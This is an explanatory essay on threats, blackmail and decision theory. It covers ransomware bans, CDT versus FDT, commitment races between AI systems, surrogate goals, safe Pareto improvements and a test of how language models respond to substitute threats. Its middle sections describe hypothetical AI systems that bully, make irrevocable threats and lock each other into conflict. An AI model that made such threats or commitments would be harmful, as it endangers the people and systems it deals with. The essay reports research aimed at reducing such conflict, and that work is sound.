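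A refusal also harms these criminals less than it harms the blackmailers in the thought experiments. Stormy harms herself if she exposes Donald. A ransomware gang loses nothing by leaving a hospital's files locked, and the Home Office notes that criminals can sell stolen data. In Parfit's terms, the gang is giving a warning rather than making a threat, and he thought a policy of ignoring threats offers no protection against warnings. A refusal still wastes the effort of the attack, but this deters only criminals who have a better use for their time.

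If criminals do learn to avoid the organisations covered by the ban, they may turn to others. A guest commentary for RUSI gives the example of a local grocer who can't process card payments after an attack and is much less able to cope than an infrastructure operator. Such a shift would repeat what happened in Argentina, where the government's refusal to pay helped make company executives the targets.

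The UK government announced on 3 December 2026 that it would go ahead with a ban on ransomware payments. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) lists hospitals, schools, councils and critical infrastructure providers among those covered. The ban is not yet law, and the government plans to include it in the forthcoming National Security Bill. Medium and large organisations will also have to report attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, points out that the announcement doesn't mention an earlier proposal to make other victims notify officials before paying.

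The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban covers them, but for security reasons it won't publish a full list of them. Martin reports that a spokesperson didn't respond when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Attackers can easily recognise a hospital or a school, so the problem mainly arises with less obvious targets, such as a private company that supplies part of the power grid.

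### What refusing needs in order to work

A rule of refusing to pay reduces the number of threats only if threateners can observe it, believe it and respond to it. Jenkins gives similar reasons why the American policy was weak. He thinks that 18 of the 356 kidnappings in his data were by people who probably didn't understand it, such as remote tribal groups. Others may have understood the policy but doubted it because of cases like the arms sales to Iran. Unknown perpetrators, who Jenkins thinks were mostly criminal gangs, carried out another 118. They wanted cash and didn't care whether it came from the US government or the victim's family.

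A government's reputation for refusing demands could make kidnapping more attractive to some terrorists. Jenkins describes groups that make demands they expect a government to reject, so that they can kill their hostages and blame the government.

Stormy meets all three conditions. She can tell what Donald would do, she trusts her own judgement, and she has no reason to threaten a man who won't pay. The record of real kidnappers shows that we can't assume a threatener is like her just because the victim has announced a policy, though it doesn't show that such a person is impossible.

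Governments also have a reason to refuse that Schwarz deliberately excluded from Donald's case. A government expects to face more kidnappers, and refusing one can help convince the next that it won't pay. In the earlier example, Donald lost 10 by paying and 100 by refusing, so he lost an extra 90 by refusing. If he expected many more demands of the same size, and one refusal would prevent at least ten of them, he would save at least 100 in future payments. A follower of CDT would then refuse, because the refusal itself would prevent those later threats.

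So even if no-concessions policies worked perfectly, their success wouldn't favour FDT over CDT. The two rules disagree about the last kidnapper a government will ever face, when refusing can no longer deter others. CDT then recommends paying if the ransom does less harm than losing the hostage. FDT may still recommend refusing if the kidnapper chose his victim by predicting whether the government would pay.

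## Two machines that can each commit first

A government that refuses to pay ransom hopes that kidnappers will adapt to its policy, but a gang can try the same thing by always killing its hostages after a refusal. Parfit's slave escaped only because the master hadn't thought of doing this. If the master had visibly bound himself to keep making threats no matter how the slave changed, becoming a threat-ignorer would have got them both killed.

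Computer programs could commit themselves more easily than people, because a programmer can write a commitment into the code and others can read it there. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes games in which each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's code before it acts. This can help both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit that program, they both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching.

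Readable code can also make things worse, because it might make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, makes this point in *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*.

### When both sides choose a rule

Suppose one program can use a threat to demand 10 from another, and both lose 100 if it carries out the threat. The victim's designer installs either Payer, which always pays, or Refuser, which never does. The threatener's designer installs either Responsive, which reads the victim's code and threatens only programs that would pay, or Committed, which threatens every program and always carries out its threats. The victim's payoff comes first in each cell.

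| | Responsive | Committed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payer | −10, 10 | −10, 10 |
| Refuser | 0, 0 | −100, −100 |

Refuser does better than Payer against Responsive threateners but worse against Committed ones. If a share *m* of threateners are Committed, Refuser's lifetime score is −100 × *m* and Payer's is −10, so Refuser is better when *m* is below 10%. The break-even point is the same as for a blackmailer who makes mistakes, because a refuser loses the same amount whether a threatener ignores her rule or misjudges it.

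However, *m* depends on what threateners expect to gain. Committed never does better than Responsive against a victim whose code is already fixed. Its only advantage is that a designer who sees it in time may install Payer. If the chance of that is *w*, and the victim is otherwise already a Refuser, Committed's expected payoff is 10 × *w* − 100 × (1 − *w*). Responsive's is zero, since a designer who sees it in time installs Refuser. Committing is therefore worthwhile if *w* is above 10/11, or about 91%.

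The victim's designer faces a similar choice. If she waits and finds a Committed threatener, she loses 10. If she installs Refuser at once, she loses nothing if the threatener's designer sees it in time and 100 if he doesn't, so she needs to be more than 90% sure that he will. The two designers can't both be right that the other will adapt, but if each is 95% sure of it, both commit and both lose 100.

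FDT doesn't remove the problem. A follower of FDT who meets Committed has to consider why its designer built it. If he would have built it whatever she did, she loses 100 by refusing and only 10 by paying, so she should pay. But if he built it because he expected followers of FDT to pay anyone who was already committed, her willingness to pay attracted him. By the figures in the table, she should refuse only if more than 90% of the Committed threateners she might meet exist for that reason, and she may not be able to tell from their code why they were built.

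### The commitment races problem

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that advanced AI systems could end up in the bottom right cell of a table like this one. He is concerned with "consequentialists", agents who choose only by expected consequences and don't care whether someone created their present options by behaving badly. Followers of CDT usually fit this description. Kokotajlo calls such agents bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless giving in would hurt their reputation too much.

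When two such agents meet, the one who commits first can largely control the other. The standard example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. A driver who visibly throws out his steering wheel wins, because the other driver must swerve or die. If both throw out their wheels at the same time, they crash.

Which agent commits "first" depends on what each had learned about the other when it committed, not necessarily on which committed earlier in time. An agent that works out that its opponent will never back down does best to give in, so each agent has a reason to commit while it still knows too little about the other to reach that conclusion.

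This affects rules that people recommend as protection against threats. Under an *updateless* rule, an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned about its situation, much like the version of FDT that chooses a whole policy at once. Kokotajlo compares adopting such a rule to making many commitments in one go. An agent might adopt the rule early to avoid being bullied, and so fix its response to opponents it has hardly thought about.

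He imagines two AI systems that each decide to resist bullies and punish them severely. But they define bullying differently, one by the Nash bargaining solution and the other by the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, two standard formulas for a fair division. When they meet years later, their earlier decisions lock them into all-out war.

Such a disagreement could arise when two machines must divide 10 units of energy and get nothing unless they agree. Machine A can use all 10 units, but machine B can use only 5. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each machine 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each machine the same fraction of the most it could have got, so A gets 6.67 and B gets 3.33. If A insists on 6.67 and B insists on 5, their demands add up to 11.67, which is more than the 10 units available. Each machine is asking only for what one theory of fairness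 allows, but each treats the other's demand as an attempt to exploit it.

Kokotajlo argues that even if brutal threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, they may be less rare among AI systems. He says an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, others might find it harder to retaliate against than a person, and its reputation might restrain it less. He adds that people do fight costly wars, especially where no authority can stop them. He isn't certain that the problem is a big one, and he doesn't claim that disaster is likely. But he describes a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly things would have gone if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He resolved to be updateless when he first learned of the idea, and he is now glad that he couldn't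 really commit to anything then.

### Thinking first, and refusing some of the time

The obvious remedy is for every agent to think carefully before committing. Kokotajlo agrees that agents would do better collectively this way, but each still has a reason to commit before the others. An agent could try to get around this by studying bargaining in general and not modelling its opponent until it has settled its own policy. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, originally relied on this idea. Within days, its writer added a note about a "potentially fatal flaw", and the post now suggests only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating. The energy example shows one weakness of not modelling the opponent. The two machines' demands clash because each thought about fairness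 without thinking about the other.

Another remedy is to make sure that nobody profits by committing in order to exploit the victim. Refusing only some of the time can be enough. Suppose the victim in the table refuses with probability *x*. A threatener who always carries out its threats expects 10 × (1 − *x*) − 100 × *x*, which is negative if *x* is above 1/11. A victim who refuses slightly more often than one time in eleven deters a Responsive threatener that can verify her refusal rate, just as Refuser does. Against Committed, she loses about 18 on average, while Refuser loses 100.

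This mixed rule never does worse than Refuser against these two threateners, and it does better than Payer when fewer than about 55% of threateners are Committed. It also limits the damage from honest disagreements about fairness. Machine B could accept A's demand for 6.67 units slightly less than 75% of the time. On average, A would then get slightly less than the 5 units that B considers fair, and the two would waste about a quarter of the energy instead of all of it.

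But the mixed rule works well only if the threatener loses a lot by carrying out a threat. If it lost 1 instead of 100, the victim would have to refuse more than 91% of the time. The rule also can't deter a threatener that fixed its policy before learning of the rule. That threatener may have expected a more timid victim, and it can't back down once it learns otherwise.

A program that resists threats must also recognise them. By Parfit's definition, a buyer who walks away from a price that would still have benefited him is carrying out a threat, because both sides lose. Most people would call him a hard bargainer, and a program that ignored all such buyers would lose a lot of business. It might instead test whether the other party would want to do the harmful act even if announcing it gained them nothing. By that test, Alice is making a threat, because she would never otherwise pay for advertisements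 attacking Bob, but a supplier who says he will take a better offer elsewhere is not. The test is less clear for the farmer who says he will stop maintaining a shared lane, since he might have stopped anyway.

### A harmless thing to threaten

Surrogate goals are meant to make failed threats less harmful without settling who should give in. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the following year. Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent who fears death threats and so makes herself care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. She may still give in, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody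 dies.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a more practical case in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob lets an AI agent run his business, and Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless he leaves the local market. Bob could build the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead.

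To put numbers on this, suppose that leaving the market costs Bob $300 and gains Alice $300, that the advertising would cost Bob $1,000, and that his agent gives in to the advertising threat 60% of the time. Without a surrogate goal, the average results of each threat are:

Alice: 0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $100 = $140

Bob: −0.6 × $300 − 0.4 × $1,000 = −$580

If Alice threatens to burn money instead, the results depend on how often the agent gives in to the new threat.

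| Agent gives in to the money-burning threat | Alice's average gain | Bob's average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% of the time | $100 | $150 |
| 60% of the time | $140 | $180 |
| 70% of the time | $180 | $210 |

At 60%, Alice does as well as before and Bob loses $400 less. At 50%, burning money is a worse threat for her, so she goes back to advertising and Bob's loss is again $580. The figure could easily be that low if the agent reasoned that burning money doesn't really hurt Bob. At 70%, threatening Bob is more profitable than before, so more people may try it. But Bob would lose only $210 per threat instead of $580, so he would still be better off unless he received about 2.8 times as many threats.

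So the threatener must do no worse by aiming at the surrogate, and the change must not make threats more attractive overall. Baumann calls a surrogate goal that meets both conditions *threatener-neutral*. He warns that if a surrogate makes threats less profitable, threateners could have a reason to punish people for adopting it, and they would aim that punishment at what those people originally cared about.

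It is hard to keep a surrogate neutral. Mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap, and death threats are illegal in a way that threats to make spheres are not. Baumann adds in a later post, *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, that the two sides usually won't know exactly how attractive each threat is. The surrogate also shouldn't distract the agent when nobody is threatening it, so Baumann chose something that rarely occurs naturally. Finally, the threatener has to believe that the agent holds the surrogate goal. Otherwise he will threaten the original goal, and the result will be no worse than before.

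At exactly 60%, Alice is indifferent between the two threats, so she might still choose the advertising. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making Bob's agent slightly less willing to give in to the advertising threat. But if Alice hasn't noticed the surrogate goal, the agent then responds to her ordinary threats in a way Bob didn't originally want.

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea and objected that the new values would be unstable. An agent who really cares about platinum spheres has a reason to adopt another surrogate goal to protect the spheres, or to drop the goal so that nobody can use it against her. Baumann replies that she could bind herself to keep the goal. An updateless agent might not need to change her values, because she could follow the policy of treating threats about spheres as seriously as death threats.

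Giving an agent pride makes it refuse threats more often. A surrogate goal leaves its response to threats unchanged but changes what happens when it refuses. In the table of four programs, a Refuser with a working surrogate goal would still clash with Committed, but its owner would lose nothing.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call a change in the instructions given to representatives a *safe Pareto improvement* if it is certain to leave every player at least as well off, however the representatives would have played. (They count a change as safe even if it makes no difference.)

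In their main example, two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each appoints a commission to decide whether to send an army to demand the desert or just defend its own borders. Aliceland's payoff is listed first.

| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia yields |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Aliceland demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland yields | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Neither parliament knows what the commissions will decide. If both countries left their armies at home and sent only their leaders, conflicting demands would not cause a war, and each country would get 1. But a country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to an armed neighbour. So each parliament tells its commission to send no army and to treat a clash between the leaders as if it were worth −3, but only if the other parliament has issued a matching instruction. Otherwise the commission sends the army.

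The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same choices. But when both make demands, each country now really gets 1 instead of −3, so its average payoff rises by 4 times the chance of war. If each commission would demand the desert a quarter of the time, as in the game's symmetric equilibrium, the chance of war is 1/16 and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. If each would demand it half the time, the average rises from 0 to 1. The parliaments can see that both countries gain without knowing how often the commissions would demand the desert.

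The commissions must go on treating a clash as a disaster. Suppose that without the agreement, Bobbesia would have yielded for fear of war, leaving Aliceland with 2. If Bobbesia's commission knew that a clash under the agreement was worth 1 and acted on that, it would demand the desert too, and Aliceland would get only 1, which is worse than it would have done without the agreement. Bob's agent has to take burned money seriously for the same reason.

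This argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and removing such options doesn't change how they play. Second, they play two games the same way if the games differ only in the names of the options and the scale of the payoffs. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that names can matter, since people sometimes coordinate on whichever option stands out. A more serious worry is that whoever sets the demands may raise them, knowing that a clash has become harmless.

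There may also be several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to adopt. If one version of the peaceful clash gave Aliceland the desert, Aliceland would prefer it and Bobbesia wouldn't. This could start a new race. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that a player can accept whichever improvement the other proposes and still avoid war. The new dispute is also less dangerous, because even the player who loses it does at least as well as it would have without the improvement.

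In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build the improvement into the programs. Two programs make their usual demands, and if these would produce a wasteful outcome, the programs "renegotiate" and switch to an outcome better for both. The two energy machines could have used such a clause if both had included it before they locked in their demands.

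### New designs and a test on language models

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, extend the idea to players who can pay each other. In their version of Chicken, each driver gets −9 if they crash and 3 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. The second driver also has a third option, to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. Conceding is always worse for the second driver than swerving, so normally that driver wouldn't do it.

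The players first make moves that have no effect by themselves, such as writing "dare" or "swerve" on paper, having agreed what each pair of moves will lead to. If only the first player writes "dare", the second concedes and the first pays her 3, so they end up with 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Every payoff *v* in the original game becomes 0.5 × *v* + 2.5, which is higher than *v* whenever *v* is below 5. Since all the payoffs change by the same formula, the players have the same reasons to write "dare" as they had to drive straight.

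Two players who both write "dare" still do badly, with −2 each. That figure requires them to agree to a lottery in which they really crash 5 times out of 12 and otherwise both swerve. Removing the crash would change the incentives, and a player who expected to win by daring might not agree to it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also let players sell an outsider a contract whose value depends on what they write. They prove that improvements of this kind exist in nearly every game in which the players' interests aren't completely opposed. In randomly generated games, their methods, especially payments between players, produced larger safe improvements than earlier methods did, and produced them substantially more often.

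All of these designs require agents that respond to a substitute threat exactly as they would to the real one. Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models can do this. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory, and threatens either to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant or to burn the money it would cost to spread them. The researchers sampled each model 20 times per scenario. They compared how often it originally gave in to the real threat with how often it gave in to the substitute after they tried to make it treat the two alike.

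They compared four methods. The simplest was a prompt that explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one. A three-step method used separate prompts to detect a money-burning threat, translate it into the ordinary threat and respond to the translation, so the model making the decision never saw any mention of burning money. A variant used a model with extra training for the translation step. The last method was to train a model further (fine-tune it) on examples of the desired responses.

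Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, the three-step method was a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. But the three-step method had the fewest side effects. On a separate set of 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, it changed roughly 1% to 5% of the models' choices, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed about 9%. The simple prompt changed slightly over 5% when the models reasoned in writing first, and more than 10% when they didn't. It also made some models worse at unrelated tasks, whereas the other methods had little or no such effect.

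The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old. GPT-3.5 refused so many translations that the three-step method gave usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Some models initially refused every threat, which would have made the test trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. The researchers had to adjust the prompts to get varied and sensible behaviour before running the test.

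The models could only give in or refuse, and no real threatener took part, so the experiment tested whether the agent treats the two threats alike, but not whether Alice would notice and switch to burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat, which would directly test whether a surrogate goal attracts more threats. A 2026 guide, *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior & reasoning*, outlines how CLR might test for a different failure, in which a model endorses commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements later.

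## Choosing a rule, or values, for an agent you build

Suppose a company tests a driverless car that picks at random each morning between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers can't tell which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving does better in the test because the accidents it avoids matter more than the minutes it adds. The company then puts thousands of careful cars on the road. Drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and they begin to cut in front of them and refuse them right of way. Journeys now take much longer than in the test, and the cars lose some of their safety advantage.

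*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) gives this example and cites reports that people bully timid driverless cars. The company tested both driving styles in the same traffic, which produced a fixed-situation score, but it needed to know how each style would do once people reacted to it. An engineer choosing a decision rule for an agent likewise needs to know how each rule would do given the blackmail it would attract.

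### What trial and error teaches the car

Bell and colleagues asked what happens when such a car learns by reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out acts and adjusts to the rewards it gets. The usual theory assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the act. In their model, called a *Newcomblike decision process*, rewards and the next situation can also depend on the agent's policy, meaning its probability of choosing each act in each situation. The model doesn't require other drivers to respond rationally.

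Their simplest example is a version of Newcomb's problem, which they say can also describe the car. Let *p* be the probability that the car holds its ground when somebody tries to cut in, and suppose that other drivers know *p*. The average rewards are:

Holding its ground: 10 × *p*

Giving way: 5 + 10 × *p*

Giving way earns the car 5 more than holding its ground, whatever other drivers expect. But the car's average is *p* × 10*p* + (1 − *p*) × (5 + 10*p*), which simplifies to 5 + 5*p*. A car that always holds its ground averages 10, and a car that always gives way averages 5.

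Bell and colleagues studied learners that keep a running estimate of what each act earns and mostly choose the act with the highest estimate. If such a learner keeps trying both acts, it will discover that giving way earns 5 more. It will then give way more and more often, other drivers will adapt, and it will end up with 5. The researchers prove that if a learner's estimates become accurate and it ends up choosing the acts it rates highest, any policy it settles on must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every act in the policy is best for an agent already following it. In Newcomb's problem only two-boxing is ratifiable, so the learner ends up two-boxing, as a follower of CDT would. A learner that stops exploring early might get stuck on one-boxing and do better, but only because it never finds out what two-boxing pays.

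Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle by Gibbard and Harper, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already gone to the city where he expects the man to be. If Death can predict only the man's policy, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, and no other policy is ratifiable. A learner that nearly always picks the option it currently rates highest can't divide its choices evenly, so it keeps switching between the cities. In a simulated variant, learners that reduced their randomness slowly enough did better. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem in which even these learners almost certainly never settle.

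They suggested looking at learners that estimate the value of whole policies, but did not conclude that engineers should abandon standard methods, since most of a car's surroundings respond to what it does and not to its policy. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a simple agent that compares policies directly. They tried it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and up to $10 in the opaque one. With these amounts, one-boxing is the better policy if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. The agent one-boxed when the predictor's accuracy was above that threshold and two-boxed when it was below.

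However, the researchers had given the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The car company would first have to find out how drivers respond to a policy that no car has yet followed in public.

### The engineer's test

A decision rule can affect which situations its follower faces. If we want to count that effect when we evaluate rules, Schwarz proposes asking which rule an engineer would choose to build an agent "scoring the most utility across its lifetime".

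Suppose that an engineer must choose between an agent that follows CDT and pays, and an agent that follows FDT and refuses. Everyone in the area threatens agents that pay, so the CDT agent loses $1,000. The FDT agent has a 0.05% chance of meeting a threatener who isn't deterred, which would cost it $1,000,000. It also has a 0.1% chance of meeting someone who punishes followers of FDT, which would cost it $400,000. Its expected loss is:

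0.0005 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $400,000 = $500 + $400 = $900

So the engineer should install FDT. If the punisher were twice as common, the expected loss would be $500 + $800 = $1,300, and the engineer should install CDT. The choice changes when the chance of meeting the punisher passes 0.125%, and in practice it would be very hard to tell whether the chance is above or below that.

Since every rule does badly in some possible environment, the engineer can't avoid making estimates like these. They would need to cover:

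- how often people will threaten the agent, how much they will demand and how much harm they can do
- what those people can observe, such as the agent's code, its past behaviour or only its maker's reputation
- how often they will threaten a refuser anyway, by mistake or because they committed themselves first
- whether anybody rewards or punishes the design itself, and how they recognise it
- how the design affects the agent's ordinary work, when nobody is threatening it
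- whether people form their expectations before or after the engineer makes the choice

These estimates must be about what installing a rule would change. Sjölander shows how much this matters in Newcomb's problem. An accurate predictor might rely on people's age, sex and education, which a new decision rule wouldn't alter. Or she might rely on eye movements, body language and brain activity, which it might. Let Δ be the increase in the chance that she predicts two-boxing if a policy-maker installs CDT instead of EDT. Let *x* be the small sum and *z* the large one. Installing CDT gains *x* and loses Δ × *z* on average, so it is the better choice when:

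Δ < *x* / *z*

With the usual sums, that means Δ must be below 0.1%. Even if the predictor is right about 90% of people as they are now, Δ could be zero, and then the only effect of installing a one-boxing rule would be to lose people $1,000. To estimate Δ, an engineer would have to change some agents' rules and see whether the predictions changed. Comparing existing one-boxers with existing two-boxers wouldn't be enough.

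An engineer who can't estimate the chance of meeting a punisher might plan for the worst case instead. Aryal and colleagues tested this approach in a gambling game where the option that usually paid more could lose the player 1,000 in "risky" worlds. A cautious agent judged each option by the worst world it thought possible, while a second agent relied on an assumed probability that the world was risky. When 99% of worlds were risky and the second agent had assumed 1%, its median loss relative to the best policy was about 610, compared with about 10 for the cautious agent. When 99% of worlds were safe and the second agent's assumption was correct, its median loss was 0.4 and the cautious agent's was about 40.

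In the blackmail example, an engineer who plans for the worst case will build an agent that pays, because a payer can lose at most $1,000 while a refuser might lose $1,000,000. But if many engineers reasoned this way, blackmail would become more profitable and more people would take it up. A worst-case analysis of a single demand leaves out this effect.

### Pride instead of a new rule

Schwarz would instead have the engineer keep CDT and change what the agent cares about, as in the version of Donald who is too proud to pay Stormy. In the worked example, a proud CDT agent refuses to pay and so loses $500 on average to undeterred threateners. If the punisher punishes only agents that follow FDT, the proud agent's loss stays at $500, however common such punishers are. If he punishes anyone who refuses blackmail, the proud agent loses as much as the FDT agent.

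The pride has to be strong. If paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000, the agent will refuse only if it values not giving in at more than $999,000. An agent that proud will also refuse to pay someone who threatens everybody regardless of how they will respond, whereas an agent that follows FDT would pay.

In *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, Pruss (2015) describes a more selective kind of pride. He imagines an agent who can lower the value he places on any outcome but can never raise it. The agent could, for example, build a robot that zaps him if he does something he wants to rule out. Before anyone threatens him, he attaches a large penalty to giving in, but only to blackmailers who predict him well and wouldn't have threatened him if they had expected a refusal. Those blackmailers then expect him to refuse, so they don't threaten him.

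Pruss designed this because an agent who simply adopts a policy of refusal would want to drop it as soon as a threat arrived. The self-punishing agent can't drop his penalty, because he can lower the value he places on an outcome but can't raise it. He could still get himself to pay by lowering the value of refusing below that of paying, but by his current values this would be worse than refusing.

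He uses penalties because a bonus for keeping commitments would give people a reason to promise things they were going to do anyway, such as eating breakfast. Rewards could cause a similar problem for an engineer, because an agent that enjoyed refusing blackmail might go looking for blackmailers. An agent that hated giving in would have no reason to.

Selective pride also shows a drawback of the method. To apply the penalty correctly, the agent has to judge whether a blackmailer would have held back if he had expected a refusal, which is much the same judgment an agent following FDT has to make. To make the proud agent's choices match FDT's more closely, the engineer has to write more of FDT's reasoning into its values.

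James, the reader who objected to Schwarz's blackmail case, thought that changing the values was cheating. He compared decision problems to unit tests, the small checks programmers run on code, and said a rule passes if it gets the highest score for the aims it was given. He argued that if we may change the aims whenever a rule fails, we can no longer distinguish goals from strategies and have no standard for comparing rules. Schwarz answered that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his own standard FDT fails these tests.

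James is right that a comparison of rules should hold the aims fixed. But an engineer wants a good agent, and has no reason to keep its values fixed if changing them works better. She should score every design, including one with a surrogate goal, by the aims she started with. Suppose a blackmailer threatens the proud agent by mistake and it refuses. Refusing was the best available choice by the agent's values, but its builder has still lost $1,000,000. If she scored each agent by its own values, she could get a perfect score by building one that wants whatever is going to happen.

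Sometimes it is easier to change something other than the agent's rule or values. Another of Schwarz's readers, who signed as D, described an aircraft with three identical autopilots and a circuit that follows the majority. If one autopilot fails, the other two outvote it. Each autopilot can reason that its command makes a difference only if the other two disagree, in which case something has gone badly wrong and the plane should land at the nearest airport. If all three follow CDT and reason like this, every flight diverts.

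Schwarz thought that this depended on the details, and that the system was in any case poorly designed. He would have each autopilot decide as though the other two weren't there, which would probably work. But he found it perplexing that CDT seemed to give the same bad advice to three human pilots voting on whether to continue, and he admitted that this was a Newcomb-like problem that would be fairly easy to set up.

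### Values that pay only if others can see them

Economists have studied when it is useful to have unusual values. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) traces their main method, the "indirect evolutionary approach", to work by Güth and Yaari in 1992. In this approach, people act on their preferences, their actions determine how well they do materially, and the preferences of those who do well spread. The standard of success is therefore separate from what the people want, just as the engineer's aims are separate from the agent's.

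According to *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), caring about something other than your own payoff directly lowers that payoff, because you no longer choose what maximizes it. But it can also change how other people treat you, and you may gain more from that than you lose. For example, pride may make you refuse a blackmailer even when giving in would be better for you, but it can also deter the blackmail.

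Hiring a manager can have the same effect, which economists call strategic delegation. Suppose that two firms sell the same product, and that the profit on each unit is 12 minus the total number of units they make. An ordinary manager maximizes profit. The owner of the first firm instead hires a manager who loves sales, and who treats each unit sold as worth 3 more than the profit on it. If each manager responds as well as possible to what they expect the other to do, the profits are:

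| Managers | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither loves sales | 16 | 16 |
| Only the first does, and the rival knows it | 18 | 9 |
| Only the first does, and the rival doesn't know it | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both do, and both know it | 10 | 10 |

The sales-loving manager helps the first firm only if the rival knows about him, because the rival then cuts production to avoid flooding the market. If the rival doesn't know, the first firm produces too much and earns less than it would have with an ordinary manager. If both owners hire sales-loving managers, both firms earn less than if neither had. By the managers' own measure, however, this outcome is worth 25 to each of them, compared with 16 for each of two ordinary managers, so an owner who used that measure would mistake a loss of 6 in profit for a gain of 9.

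Research on evolved preferences also finds that visibility matters. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) explains that observable preferences work like commitments, and reports the economist Larry Samuelson's criticism that the field's new results always depend on perfect observation. *Smart Transformations* (2015) concludes that when nobody can observe preferences, the approach "leads to no new results" beyond those of ordinary evolutionary game theory. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) cites one exception, a model in which several hidden biases survive because each roughly corrects for the errors of the others, but a dislike of paying blackmailers can't deter them if it is hidden.

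In the same paper, the ability to hide or fake preferences evolves along with the preferences. This seriously complicates the engineer's task, because the most profitable agent might be one that looks proud but pays blackmailers. Once blackmailers have met a few such agents, they will stop trusting apparent pride, and agents that really are proud will lose their protection. So the engineer has to make the agent proud and give it a way to prove it, perhaps by letting others inspect its code.

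### FDT in an evolutionary contest

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) tests decision rules by letting simulated agents compete. The agents play a game many times with random partners. The program then copies some of the more successful agents, removes some of the less successful, and occasionally changes an agent's type at random.

In the main experiment, 10,000 agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two cooperators get 7 each and two defectors get 4 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. A third of the agents always cooperate, a third always defect, as followers of CDT do in a single round, and a third follow FDT. Before choosing, each agent receives a signal of its partner's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent cooperates if the signal indicates another FDT agent, since a partner running the same procedure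 will probably do the same, and otherwise defects. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, defectors 6.1 and unconditional cooperators 3.1. FDT agents later take over most of the population.

When the signal was right only 60% of the time, FDT agents always defected and did no better than CDT agents. They began to win at about 65% accuracy. They also took over when defectors started out about nine times as common, but only because random changes kept producing more FDT agents. Without those changes, the proportions stayed about the same.

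Topper also tried Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, using prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. One-boxers average 0.99 × 10,000 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 9,910, because they take the small prize when they see that the large one is missing. Two-boxers average 1,100. FDT spread quickly even when the whole population started with CDT. In three of six runs with random prizes and random accuracy, FDT quickly dominated.

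In a third game, agents had to guess two-thirds of the average guess, and the population settled at about 78% FDT and 22% CDT. This result is weaker evidence about the decision rules, because the CDT agents ignored one another when estimating the average. Topper admits this made them rather shallow.

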